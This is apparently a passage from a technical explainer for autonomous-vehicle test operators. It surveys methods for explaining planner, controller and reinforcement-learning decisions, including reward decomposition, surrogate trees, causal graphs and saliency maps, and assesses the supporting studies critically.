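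Their software turns such a question into an extra constraint, and the original planner solves the problem again. The software then checks the new plan against the original problem and displays both plans. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) defines this kind of comparison as a list of the actions that were kept, removed or added, and the difference in plan cost.

In a warehouse example, a user asks why a robot called Tom sets up a shelf long before another robot, Jerry, delivers a pallet to it. The planner then has to make a new plan that delays Tom's action by at least eight minutes. In that plan, Tom is still in the way when Jerry arrives, and the delivery finishes 7.5 minutes later.

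The supply drone's operator could ask for a path over the ridge in the same way. The planner might return one that scores worse than the valley path, or report that no ridge path satisfies the clearance rule. If it runs out of time instead, a ridge path may still exist. When Krarup and colleagues generated 840 such questions automatically, the planner found no plan for 86 within the time limit, usually three minutes, but it did not prove any of them impossible.

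The forced plan can even be better than the original. In one logistics problem, replacing an action cut the plan's duration by about a third, because the planner had missed the better plan in the time available. In such a case, the answer to "Why not the ridge?" is that the planner failed to find the better plan.

Krarup and colleagues also ran a study with 20 volunteers. Ten saw the original and forced plans with the differences highlighted, and ten saw the plans side by side without highlighting. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. The study did not test whether either group judged plans more accurately.

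### Correcting a wrong picture of the task

Sometimes the planner uses constraints that the operator doesn't know about. If the planner's map now contains a no-fly zone over the ridge, an operator who remembers that route as open and hasn't been told of the change will find the valley route absurd.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) treats explanation as correcting the user's beliefs. The planner has a model of the task, including its map, available actions, goals and costs. The user's idea of that model may be wrong. An explanation is a set of corrections that makes the planner's plan the best one in the user's version too. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes how a program can find these corrections by searching through the facts it could tell the user.

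Listing every difference between the two models is always enough, but the list may be long. The smallest sufficient set is easier to understand, but a later correction can undermine it. Suppose the operator accepts the valley route after learning that the ridge is closed. The next day, the operator learns that a third route has reopened, and the valley route looks wrong again because nobody has mentioned the strong winds on the third route. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a longer kind of explanation that stays valid after later corrections. It would suit an operator who receives explanations over a week of tests.

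Two studies were based on a search-and-rescue robot whose map differed from its supervisor's. In one, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 routes by marking up the supervisor's map. Most explanations listed all the differences when the instructions didn't ask for brevity, and the smallest sufficient set when they did. Participants were more convinced that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and some added comparisons with other routes.

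In the other study, 27 people judged whether the robot's routes were the best available, and those who requested explanations were usually right. But the study had no control group without explanations, so the result does not show how much the explanations helped.

The method also requires a model of what the user believes. According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), an early version assumed that the user's model was known, and a later one allowed for several possible models. Both covered only optimal plans, whereas real planners often produce plans that are good but not optimal.

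A more serious problem for test operators is that the method corrects only the user, not the planner. An operator who has flown supplies through these mountains for years may know about a power line missing from the planner's map. The list of differences is still useful then, but the operator should check each item before accepting it, and engineers may have to correct the planner instead.

A robot can also avoid the need for an explanation by taking the route the user expects. In the second study, those routes had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's best routes.

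### Explaining trade-offs between objectives

A planner often minimises a weighted sum of costs, such as flight time and expected damage. Even when the planner and the operator use the same map, the weights may not match the unit's priorities.

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, explain such a planner's choice by comparing it with alternatives. For each objective, their software looks for a plan that does better on that objective and is otherwise as good as possible, then reports the gains and losses from switching to it. In one example, a delivery robot could have arrived five minutes sooner, but its expected number of collisions would have been 0.4 higher. If no plan improves on an objective, the software reports that the current plan is already the best on that objective.

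They tested this in a controlled study with 99 valid participants. Each received a list of prices for travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas, and judged in three scenarios whether the robot's route was the best at those prices. Everyone saw the route and its estimated consequences, and 50 also saw the explanations.

The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times higher with explanations, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.03 to 7.12. The authors also describe this as being 3.8 times more likely to be right, which overstates the effect. For a typical participant and scenario, their statistical model implies these approximate chances of a correct answer:

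| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's priorities match the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| Robot's priorities differ | 44% | 75% |

Test operators most need to catch a robot that has the wrong priorities. Without explanations, participants were right less than half the time in that case, yet the mismatch in priorities did not significantly affect their confidence. These results are better evidence than a satisfaction rating because the task had correct answers. But the explanations also gave participants routes to compare, so the study does not show how much of the benefit came from seeing those routes and how much came from the explanatory text.

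### Binding constraints and safety overrides

Some controllers, such as those using model predictive control, plan as they act. The controller predicts the upcoming motion, finds the sequence of commands that minimizes its objective function while satisfying its constraints, issues the first command and then repeats the process. Its current command may therefore be a response to a predicted event that hasn't happened yet.

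*Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) gives the example of a greenhouse that must stay below 25°C. It is 22°C inside, but the controller starts cooling because it predicts 28°C three steps later. An explanation based only on current readings would miss the reason.

The reason is often a binding constraint, a limit that stops the controller from choosing a course with a lower objective value. Optimisation programs can compute a multiplier, or shadow price, for each constraint, which is the rate at which the objective would fall if engineers loosened that limit slightly. In the radio-mast example, suppose the planner chooses a distance y from the mast to minimise (y − 45)², subject to y ≥ 100. The best choice is 100 m, where the objective is 55² = 3,025 and the multiplier is 2 × 55 = 110. Cutting the limit to 99 m lowers the objective to 54² = 2,916, a drop of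 109, close to the predicted 110.

The multiplier does not reliably predict the effect of larger changes. At that rate, cutting the limit to 30 m would reduce the cost by 70 × 110 = 7,700, but the whole cost is only 3,025, and the limit stops binding at 45 m. Multipliers can also be ambiguous. If a no-fly zone imposes the same 100 m limit, the program may assign the 110 to either constraint or divide it between them, although loosening only one would not reduce the cost.

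Naagarajan and colleagues therefore check the constraint with the largest multiplier by solving the problem again. They combine the result with a map of physical causes and with patterns in past data, and a language model turns the findings into sentences. On greenhouse cases, their explanations scored 0.478 for agreement with human-annotated causes, compared with 0.311 for LIME, a common method that estimates the influence of each input. They report that calibrating for a particular application raises the score to about 0.88.

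Experts rated the explanations' accuracy at 3.29 out of 5 on average but agreed little with one another. Explanations were incomplete in 14 of 176 scenarios. The tests covered greenhouses, building climate control and a chemical process, so they provide no direct evidence about vehicles. The method requires access to the controller's equations and does not yet work for controllers that are learned black boxes.

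Even a controller with readable equations can confuse the people who work with it. *Explainable LP-MPC* (2025) reports that in some industrial controllers, a small shift in a limit can change which constraints bind and thus the whole control strategy. Operators who don't understand the result may switch the controller off.

After a safety override, the operator can learn from the log how small the safety margin was, which command the filter blocked and what it substituted. But the vehicle might have stayed safe without the override.

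Engineers can judge a single override by starting a replay just before it and letting the blocked command through. They can't learn how many accidents the filter prevented by counting overrides or by rerunning the whole mission without the filter. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) points out that each intervention changes the course that follows, so the number of necessary interventions can differ from the number of safety violations without a filter.

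## Explaining a single mission decision

On a breezy morning in the test week, the supply drone takes the ridge route, although the operator expected the sheltered valley. The log shows that the planner and controller carried out the policy's choice, so the operator can look for the reason in the policy. The log also contains the action values, 34 for the ridge and 22 for the valley. They confirm that the policy favoured the ridge but don't show what the drone would gain or lose on each route.

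### Splitting an action value into its parts

The drone's reward is a sum of separate rewards for delivery, flight time, battery use and damage, which in this example comes from terrain hazards. In ordinary training, the system adds these up at every step and learns only from the total. Reward decomposition keeps them apart. For each component c, the system learns a separate action value Q_c(s,a), which counts only rewards of that type. Added together, the components give the ordinary action value:

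Q(s,a) = Σ_c Q_c(s,a)

The policy still picks the action with the highest total. To explain a choice, software subtracts the foil's value from the chosen action's value for each component:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, action taken) − Q_c(s, foil)

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, call the resulting list a reward difference explanation and display it as a bar chart. For the drone, the numbers might be:

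| Component | Ridge | Valley | Ridge minus valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 76 | 80 | −4 |
| Time | −22 | −10 | −12 |
| Terrain hazard | −16 | −36 | +20 |
| Battery | −4 | −12 | +8 |
| Total | 34 | 22 | +12 |

The shorter route over the ridge takes longer because the drone has to fly slowly in this wind. The delivery reward counts for slightly less because it comes later, but the route uses less battery and avoids the valley's steep walls.

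The bars change when the foil is turning back. Suppose turning back has values of 0 for delivery, −6 for time, −4 for hazard and −2 for battery, for a total of −12. The ridge is 76 points better than turning back on delivery and worse on everything else. Terrain hazard, the main reason for choosing the ridge over the valley, now counts against the ridge.

### Minimal sufficient explanations

Four bars are easy to read, but some systems have many more reward components. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention a video game with more than ten. Erwig, Fern and colleagues therefore proposed the minimal sufficient explanation in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*. It is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined.

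The ridge's disadvantages are 4 points on delivery and 12 on time, or 16 in total. Software finds the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them by adding advantages from the largest down until their sum exceeds 16. Terrain hazard alone contributes 20, so the explanation needs only that advantage and omits the 8 points for battery.

Juozapaitis and colleagues also list a set of disadvantages, to show why the explanation needs every advantage it lists. The software leaves out the smallest listed advantage and looks for the fewest disadvantages that together outweigh the remaining listed advantages. For the drone, terrain hazard is the only listed advantage, so no advantages remain once it is left out. A single disadvantage is then enough, and the method picks the largest one, time. The operator would read that the ridge's lower terrain hazard outweighs all its disadvantages, chiefly the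 longer flight.

Erwig and colleagues tried the idea on a simulated agent that gathers fruit while avoiding lightning. It had nine components, one for lightning and one for each of eight fruit locations. In one comparison, three pieces of fruit worth a total of 0.22 outweighed four disadvantages worth a total of 0.20. In the vast majority of comparisons, a single component was enough.

A short explanation can leave out something the operator needs. The battery advantage is irrelevant to this morning's choice, but it may determine the route in winter, when cold weakens the battery. With only four components, there is little reason to omit any.

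### Learning the parts correctly

The components must all be calculated for the same future actions. Suppose that halfway along the valley, the drone can continue, with a delivery value of 80 and a hazard value of −36, or turn back, with values of 0 and −10. Ignoring time and battery, continuing has a total value of 44 and turning back has a total value of −10. If each component is learned separately using its own best next action, the delivery value is based on continuing and the hazard value on turning back. They add up to 70, which no flight can achieve.

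An earlier training method, Hybrid Reward Architecture, has this flaw. Juozapaitis and colleagues used it to train an agent in a grid world with gold, treasure and cliffs. The agent stood directly below a treasure chest and kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the run, and the gold component's value estimate still included gold that the agent could collect later.

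Their own method first finds the next action with the highest total value, a⁺, and then moves every component towards the value it would have if the agent took that action:

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

Here r_c is the reward of type c just received and s′ is the new state. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that this leads to the correct component values when the values fit in a table. The proof does not apply to neural networks, though the method came close to the exact values in the grid world.

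They also tested another method that learns component values for the policy used in training, including its random exploratory actions. If a drone trained this way sometimes turned at random near a cliff, its hazard values would reflect those turns, even though the drone would not make them on a real mission. An operator should therefore ask which training method produced the bars, because they may describe a policy that differs from the one under test.

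### What the bars leave out

Even a sound training method produces only estimates. If the valley's true hazard value is −22 instead of −36, the valley is worth 36 and the drone should have taken it. The bars would still correctly explain why the drone chose the ridge, because the policy acted on that wrong estimate. An operator who knows the valley may recognise that the hazard bar is far too long, and can ask engineers to compare the estimate with results from simulated flights.

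Test operators can spot some errors without knowing the terrain. For example, a component that consists only of penalties can never have a positive value, so a positive estimate must be wrong. Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive estimates for such components in a simulated lunar lander trained with the flawed method, and traced them to the program that adjusts the network during training.

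Landers trained by the sounder methods had a different problem. Near the landing pad, the crash penalty should have mattered most, but the choice between firing the main engine and doing nothing depended mainly on the rewards for low speed and closeness to the pad. These were shaping rewards, which engineers add to guide training. The landers consistently landed safely, so their landing records would not have revealed the problem. If low speed and closeness to the pad stopped being good signs of a safe landing, for example on rough ground, little else in such a policy might prevent a crash.

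A bar also combines the probability of an event with the penalty the engineers chose for it. Suppose a crash is the only terrain hazard and carries a penalty of 400 points. Ignoring discounting, a value of −36 then means a 9% chance of crashing in the valley, and −16 means a 4% chance on the ridge. If the penalty is 4,000 points, the same bars mean 0.9% and 0.4%. The explanation "lower terrain hazard" is equally true in both cases, but a unit that can accept a 0.4% chance of losing the drone may not accept 4%, so the operator needs the penalties as well as the bars.

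Engineers also have to name the components before training, and the bars can't show anything the reward omits. If the unit cares about noise over a village but the reward has no noise component, no bar will show that one route is louder. If one hazard component covers both collisions and lost radio contact, the operator can't tell which one made the valley unattractive.

In *CrystalBox*, Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024) relax the requirement to decompose the reward before training. They leave the finished policy unchanged, run it many times in a simulator and record how much of each reward component follows each action. Some runs begin with an exploratory action, so that the data also cover actions the policy rarely takes. They then train a separate network to predict the value of each component. The method works even for policies that don't calculate action values, but the reward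 must still divide into meaningful components.

Patel and colleagues designed the method for computer systems, such as video streaming, in which every step earns a reward. They warn that their estimates may vary widely when rewards are rare. The drone earns its delivery reward only at the end of a flight, so engineers might need many simulated flights to estimate that reward well.

Finally, the bars don't show what in the scene produced them. A hazard value of −36 might be due to the valley walls, a strong gust or a faulty wind sensor. Methods that rank the inputs, such as LIME, address this question, but they may not explain the choice. In one of Patel and colleagues' examples, a video-streaming system chose medium quality in one situation and high quality in a similar one. LIME listed similar inputs for both choices. The component values showed that the system expected the video to stall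 in only one of the situations.

The two kinds of explanation can work together. Once the operator knows that hazard decided the route, engineers can change one input at a time, such as the wind reading, and see whether the hazard bar changes. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that trains a decision tree to imitate the policy and automatically extracts the conditions that lead to an action. For the drone, these might be "wind below 8 metres a second and battery above 60%". The tool is meant for people who don't know reinforcement learning, and it also displays the expected future reward. However, the conditions come from the tree, so they may differ from the policy's.

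### What evaluators could see in simulated air combat

Researchers at Cranfield University in England have applied reward decomposition to aircraft. *Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent* (Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues, 2023) presents two use cases in which AI experts and non-experts could use the method to evaluate and debug a policy. A longer paper, *Towards Global Explainability of Artificial Intelligence Agent Tactics in Close Air Combat* (Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues, 2024), shows in more detail what an evaluator sees.

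The agent in the 2024 paper fights one opponent in a simplified, two-dimensional simulation. It can take nine actions, such as slowing down while turning right. Its reward has three components: pointing at the opponent, being behind it and keeping a suitable distance. The evaluator's screen shows three values for each of the nine actions.

In one situation, the opponent was ahead and within firing range, and the agent slowed down and turned right. Its values for pointing and for being behind were higher than its value for distance. However, its values for the other eight actions were nearly the same, including those for speeding up and turning right, which Saldiran and colleagues expected to be lower because that action would put the aircraft in front of its opponent.

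A good move and a dangerous one can normally have similar values when each action lasts only a moment, but similar values could also mean that the policy barely distinguishes the two moves. To find out which explanation applies, engineers could simulate the dangerous turn for several seconds and compare the results.

In another case, the agent started two flights from mirror-image positions. It made mirror-image turns towards its target but got close only in the first flight. Twenty seconds into the second, slowing down had the highest total value, mainly because of the component for being behind the opponent, but the distance component favoured speeding up and turning left. A single action value would have hidden this conflict. An operator who saw it could ask for more test flights that start from that side.

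Saldiran and colleagues interpreted these displays themselves, so the cases don't show whether a test pilot would notice the same problems. They also found that the values could jump within a short time, which made the bars hard to follow during a fight. The display may therefore suit a paused replay better than live flight.

When a system has several aircraft, explanations must also account for the fact that one aircraft may act to help another. *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics* (Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues, 2025) adapts various explanation methods to simulated air combat with several agents. *MIXTAPE*, Kitware's software tool for multi-agent systems, tracks the reward components throughout a run, so users can see, for example, when agents put reaching an objective ahead of engaging enemies.

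### Explaining a choice by its expected outcomes

Operators usually think about events, such as a late arrival or a lost radio link, rather than reward points. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* describes how to explain a choice using such events. Software simulates both the policy and the foil, which is the alternative the user asks about, from the current state. Small classifiers, trained to recognise particular conditions and outcomes, translate both simulations into words the user knows. The software then removes whatever the two have in common.

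The result might be that the drone would arrive four minutes later if it flew over the ridge, but would lose radio contact twice and pass within 20 m of a cliff if it flew through the valley. The operator can check these statements against maps and experience. The 82 participants in a pilot survey tended to prefer explanations of the whole policy to explanations of the next action alone. The survey measured preferences, so it doesn't show which kind of explanation helps people predict behaviour.

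A simulation that takes the most probable next state at every step produces a single clear sequence of events but can leave out the main danger. Suppose the ridge has ten gusty stretches, each with a 2% chance of a crash. Safe passage is the most probable result on every stretch, so the simulation shows no crash, even though the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. To reveal this risk, engineers have to run many random simulations and report how often each outcome occurs.

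The simulator's outcomes may also differ from those the policy learned to predict, as in the blackjack example of Yau and colleagues. They therefore record, during training, which future states the system predicts it will visit after each action. To explain a choice, they subtract the predicted future of the second-best action from that of the best one. The difference shows which states the system predicts it will visit more, or less, because of its choice.

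One reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), a machine-learning conference, thought such disagreements were probably a problem in practice but wanted evidence from realistic cases. The method has also had trouble with scale. When Yau and colleagues applied it to a neural network that drove a simulated taxi, the explanations were noticeably less sharp.

A test operator can learn from a simulation that disagrees with the recorded expectation. If the recorded expectation includes frequent crashes in the valley but a good simulator shows almost none, the drone may have avoided the valley because of a training error. It might then avoid other safe valleys too.

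### When the policy expects its rewards

Action values also hide timing. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a simulated drone that can collect four coins worth 1 point each on one path or a treasure worth 4 points at the end of another. With a discount factor of 0.95, the paths have action values of 3.52 and 3.26. The rewards behind these totals arrive at very different times:

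| Path | Now | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Treasure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

Before discounting, both paths are worth 4 points. The drone takes the coins only because they come sooner.

Towers and colleagues have the network predict a list of future rewards instead of a single total. The last number covers all rewards beyond the chosen horizon. They retrained existing agents for Atari video games this way, and the retrained agents performed almost as well as the originals.

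The list would help the supply drone's operator locate a risk. A hazard value of −36 could come from a single narrow pass or from small dangers all along the valley. If almost all of that value falls at the fourth decision, the unit may be able to send the drone around that one place. Locating the risk this way requires separate lists for delivery, time, hazard and battery, a combination that Towers and colleagues leave to future work.

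A half-hour flight has 36,000 motor commands, far too many to predict one by one, so Towers and colleagues let the network group neighbouring steps. Thirty groups of 1,200 commands would each cover one minute of the flight, but the operator could no longer see when within that minute the expected reward would come.

For some tasks, the list also shows the policy's estimated probability of an outcome. If a delivery always earns 100 points and can happen only once, an expected reward of 90 for a given step, after removing the discount, means an estimated 90% chance of delivery at that step. This calculation doesn't work when penalties vary in size, because a likely small penalty and an unlikely large one can have the same expected value.

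### Causal graphs

A causal graph shows how one event leads to another, which reward bars and lists of outcomes don't. For example, it might have an arrow from strong wind to slow flight and another from slow flight to late delivery. Each arrow means that changing the first event would change the second.

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, build such graphs from recordings of a trained agent. They tested the method with experts on MicroRTS, a simple strategy game in which two sides gather resources, build units and fight. The method has four steps:

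1. Experts name features that people understand, such as the number of barracks on each side.
2. Software replays many games and records how these features change.
3. For each pair of features, a statistical model estimates how much a change in one affects the next change in the other, with the remaining features held constant.
4. The software draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the model's estimates have the same sign.

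A global graph summarises all the games, while a local graph applies the same models to one moment and gives each arrow a strength. In one game, the local graph linked blue barracks to more blue ranged units, which in turn were linked to fewer red heavy units. A few steps later, a ranged unit from the new barracks destroyed a red heavy unit.

The method assumes that the list of features includes everything that affects both ends of an arrow. Suppose a unit sends heavy loads mostly at dusk, and poor light causes rough landings. If the list omits light, the graph could show an arrow from heavy loads to rough landings. The operator might then ban heavy loads when the real problem is landing in poor light. Zhang and colleagues added elapsed game time to their models to avoid such mistakes.

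They also caution that the graphs are surrogates for the policy's behaviour and don't reconstruct what happens inside its network. To check the match, they used local graphs to predict actions and compared the results with those of a decision tree:

| Task | Decision tree | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| Lunar lander | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| Two-player Pong | 88.3% | 90.2% |
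| Small version of MicroRTS | 80.3% | 86.0% |

The graphs did better on three of the four tasks, but the test included only cases in which the graph had an arrow leading to the action. In the strategy game, the prediction was still wrong about one time in seven.

Eight experienced strategy game players, who averaged more than 1,000 hours of play each, then tried the graphs. Given a moment in a game, they chose from several answers what would happen a few steps later. Each participant did this with a local graph and, on different questions, with SHAP values, which score how much each input contributed to an output. With the graph, 8 of 8 answers were correct, compared with 4 of 8 with SHAP values.

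These totals suggest that each participant answered one question in each condition. If so, four people did better with the graph, four did equally well with and without it, and nobody did worse. If the graph had no effect, four differences would still all point the same way one time in eight. The 95% confidence intervals for the true success rates are wide, from 63% to 100% with the graph and from 16% to 84% without it. Zhang and colleagues say that the study was too small for a statistical comparison.

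The conditions also differed in access to the recording. Participants with SHAP values could look back at earlier moments, while those with the graph could not. A larger study would need to give both groups the same access.

A study of this size can still show how people misread an explanation. One expert struggled to understand arrows running in both directions between two kinds of blue unit. Each arrow meant that more of one kind led to fewer of the other. After the experimenter explained this, the expert recognised a trade-off, since the two kinds compete for the same production. A test operator looking at a similar loop between speed and battery charge might need the same help.

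## Explaining motor control

Reward bars and expected outcomes suit choices between a few alternatives, but a motor policy outputs a stream of numeric commands. A useful explanation therefore covers many commands at once, showing which sensor readings they depend on, where they change abruptly and in what conditions they fail. Engineers need this to repair the policy. Operators need it when late braking or a safety takeover gives them a reason to look below the mission level, and they need it expressed in terms of speed, wind and distance.

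### Fitting a readable copy

A surrogate model is a simpler model that engineers train to imitate a policy so that people can read it. Saulières counts 34 papers that do this, half of them with decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the quay closer than 20 m?", and ends in a leaf that holds the output. Engineers build and check one in five steps:

1. Run the policy and record the states it encounters.
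2. Record the command that the policy issues in each state.
3. Fit a tree that predicts the command from the state.
4. Measure fidelity, which is how closely the tree's commands match the policy's, on states kept out of the fitting.
5. Let the tree control the simulated vehicle and compare the result with the policy's. This is a closed-loop test, because each command affects the next state.

In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) approximated a policy that docks a simulated ship in Trondheim harbour from up to 400 m away. The policy sets three thruster forces and two thruster angles at every step. An ordinary decision tree gives the same command for every state in a leaf, which is too crude for steering, so they used a linear model tree, in which each leaf has a linear formula for each command.

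Suppose one leaf sets a thruster's force, in kilonewtons, to 2 × distance − 40 × speed + 10. At 20 metres from the berth and 0.5 metres per second, the force is 40 − 20 + 10 = 30 kilonewtons. To measure each feature's importance, the researchers ignore the constant and divide the feature's term by the sum of the terms' absolute values. Distance gets 40/60, or 67%, and speed gets −20/60, or −33%, which is negative because speed reduces the force.

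This calculation leaves out the questions that led to the leaf. If the formula applies only within 15 m of an obstacle, the obstacle determined which formula the tree used, yet the calculation gives it zero importance.

The first tree had 681 leaves, and its commands differed from the policy's by an average of 8% to 9% of their range. When the tree steered the ship, it failed about 3% more often than the policy. The tree and the policy differed most in runs where the policy failed, so Gjærum and colleagues suggest that a large difference could trigger an alarm.

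Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, improved the trees by fixing the order of the questions. The tree first splits on the ship's position and heading relative to the berth, then on the nearest obstacle, and then on velocity. A tree with 467 leaves and no fixed order had average errors of 4% to 8%. With the fixed order, a tree with 312 leaves had errors of about 1% to 2%, and one with only 100 leaves had errors of about 2% to 3%. The 100-leaf tree is still too large for a person to grasp as a whole, but anyone can follow the path to one of its leaves, which takes at most 11 questions.

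The errors are hard to interpret because the effect of each command depends on the others. A wrong angle has no effect if the thruster's force is zero, but small errors in several thrusters can add up to a very different push on the ship. The researchers therefore also compared the total forces and the paths. On a path close to the harbour boundary, the policy still did better than the trees. Elsewhere, a tree sometimes reached the berth by a different path, so its error was high even though it docked successfully.

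### What 98% agreement can hide

Two surrogate trees can agree with the supply drone's motor policy equally often but differ in how well they explain its landings. In a half-hour flight, the policy issues 36,000 commands, 600 of them in the last 30 seconds, when the drone lands in gusts. A tree that got every landing command wrong and matched all the others would agree with the policy 98.3% of the time, but it would be useless as a guide to how the drone lands. A tree with 600 small errors scattered over level flight would have the same score and be a fair guide to the landing.

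Engineers can avoid this trap by reporting fidelity separately for take-off, cruise, gusts and landing. They can also weight each error by its consequences, as in VIPER, a method by Bastani and colleagues. The weight is the action value of the best action minus that of the tree's action:

max Q(s,a′) − Q(s, tree's action)

If the penalty for a wrong command is 0.01 points in cruise and 1 point just above the ground, the second tree's errors add up to 6 penalty points and the first tree's to 600.

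Another problem is that the states used for testing usually come from the policy's own runs, most of which go well. Once the tree controls the vehicle, its small errors add up and soon take the vehicle into states that are missing from the tree's training data, which engineers call covariate shift. This matters even if the tree is used only to explain the policy, because a gust can push the vehicle into the same rare states, where the tree's explanation is least reliable.

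One remedy is to collect such states on purpose. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, added random noise to a policy's commands while recording, so the data would include its recoveries from near-failures. The policy balanced a pole on a moving cart, a standard toy problem, and the surrogate was a decision tree that makes at most seven checks.

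They also gave the tree a feature from control engineering, "pole urgency", which is the pole's angle plus a constant times its angular velocity. Ordinary trees split on one feature at a time, so they need many splits to capture how angle and velocity combine. With a constant of 0.2, a pole that leans 0.05 radians and is falling at 0.3 radians a second has an urgency of 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11. A pole that leans just as far but is swinging back at the same speed has an urgency of −0.01, so one split on urgency separates the two cases.

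The tree balanced the pole in all 50 test episodes. However, it has at most 128 leaves, each with one fixed force, and it switched rapidly between pushing left and right where the policy had pushed smoothly. An operator reading the tree could wrongly conclude that the vehicle oscillates under the policy. The paper reports that the pole swings about 0.5 radians either way, which cannot be right because the pole counts as fallen at 0.21.

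Two surrogates can match a policy equally well but differ greatly in how well they explain it. In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) fitted two surrogates to a policy that controls a simulated four-legged robot. One separates the regular gait from corrections due to sensor readings, while the other adds up the outputs of many small trees. Each accounted for nearly 98% of the variation in the policy's commands during normal walking. When the researchers introduced 37 sensor faults, the first surrogate identified the faulty sensor in 27 cases and the second in 5.

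The researchers also used the diagnoses to correct the sensor readings before they reached the policy. The robot walked properly in 259 of 640 episodes without corrections, 429 with corrections guided by the first surrogate, and 277 with corrections guided by the second. The researchers had selected ten of the faults during development because their method did well on similar trials, but it still identified 19 of the other 27. The gap in walking was smaller on two other simulated robots. A surrogate's accuracy in normal operation is weak evidence of its accuracy during faults, so an operator who wants to know what happens when a sensor fails should ask for its record on faults.

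A good surrogate can also suggest new tests. *ORCAID* (2026) describes rule-based surrogates for continuous commands and scores them by their error and the reward they earn when they replace the policy. Software then mirrors a rule, for example from left turns to right turns, and overrides the policy with it. If the vehicle does better than it did under the policy alone, the policy is weaker on that side, like the air combat agent that reached its target from only one of two mirror-image starts.

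### One display for seafarers, another for developers

Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues designed two displays for the docking trees. The developer's display plots every state, command and importance value over time and shades the gap between the tree and the policy. The seafarer's display draws the thruster forces and angles on a picture of the ship, next to four bars for distance to the berth, velocity, obstacles and heading.

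The designs differ because their users do different jobs. A developer works in a simulator without time pressure and looks for edge cases. A seafarer on board wants to avoid them, may have to intervene within seconds, and has other instruments to watch. A test operator knows ships as a seafarer does but looks for edge cases as a developer does, often with time to study a recording afterwards. The four bars are a sensible starting point for test operators, with the developer's plots available for moments that look odd.

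The bars are easy to misread. A long velocity bar means that velocity strongly affected the commands, not that the ship was moving fast. The software adds up each input's absolute importance across all five commands, so the bar also doesn't show whether velocity raised or lowered the thrust. The researchers had not tested either display on users.

### Saliency maps

If a policy steers by camera, the features are pixels. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect the output. One method blurs a small region, runs the network again, measures how much the output changes, and repeats this across the image. Other methods mask whole objects or calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

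People then interpret the saliency map as showing what the policy has learned. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) identified 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers on reinforcement learning. Forty of them offered an explanation of an agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested three such stories on agents that play Atari video games, by changing the game itself:

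- **Aiming at a tunnel.** In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The map lit up around a gap in the wall, which fits a popular story that agents learn to aim there. When the researchers shifted the wall sideways, the gap was still there but the saliency changed. It depended heavily on the gap's position on the screen.
- **Using the score as a guide.** In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Altering the score harmed the agent's play to very different degrees, yet the saliency remained similar.
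- **Watching nearby enemies.** Enemies close to the player seemed to be more salient. Measurements showed almost no relation between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on it.

Part of the problem is that blurring pixels produces images the game could never show. The resulting saliency map shows how the network responds to a damaged picture, but people use it to explain how the agent responds to a different situation. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but can't confirm them. If a map highlights a radio mast, engineers should move the mast in the simulator and see whether the drone steers differently.

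Later researchers have developed more systematic tests. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) describes two. In the first, engineers replace the network's learned weights with random ones. If the saliency map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. In the second, they start with a fully distorted image, restore the most salient parts first, and track how quickly the agent's confidence in its action returns. Neither test checks the conclusions people draw from the map, so a map can pass both and still mislead an operator.

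In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) tested more directly whether attention identifies the objects that affect a driving decision. Attention is the set of weights inside some networks that control how much information flows from each object to the output. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed one object at a time and measured how the car's planned speed and path changed. Attention identified the important objects well on straight, single-lane roads but less well on multi-lane roads and at intersections, where an operator would most want an explanation.

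An object counted as relevant only if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2 m/s or the path by more than 1.5 m on average. The thresholds are high because listing the same objects in a different order could cause changes nearly that large. The network learned by imitating another driving program, so the figures may differ for a network trained by reinforcement learning.

In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) address the lack of a known right answer by rebuilding the Atari game console in software, so that researchers can compare an attribution with the machine's actual workings. This comparison can expose a bad attribution method, but it can't show that an explanation of a particular drone is correct.

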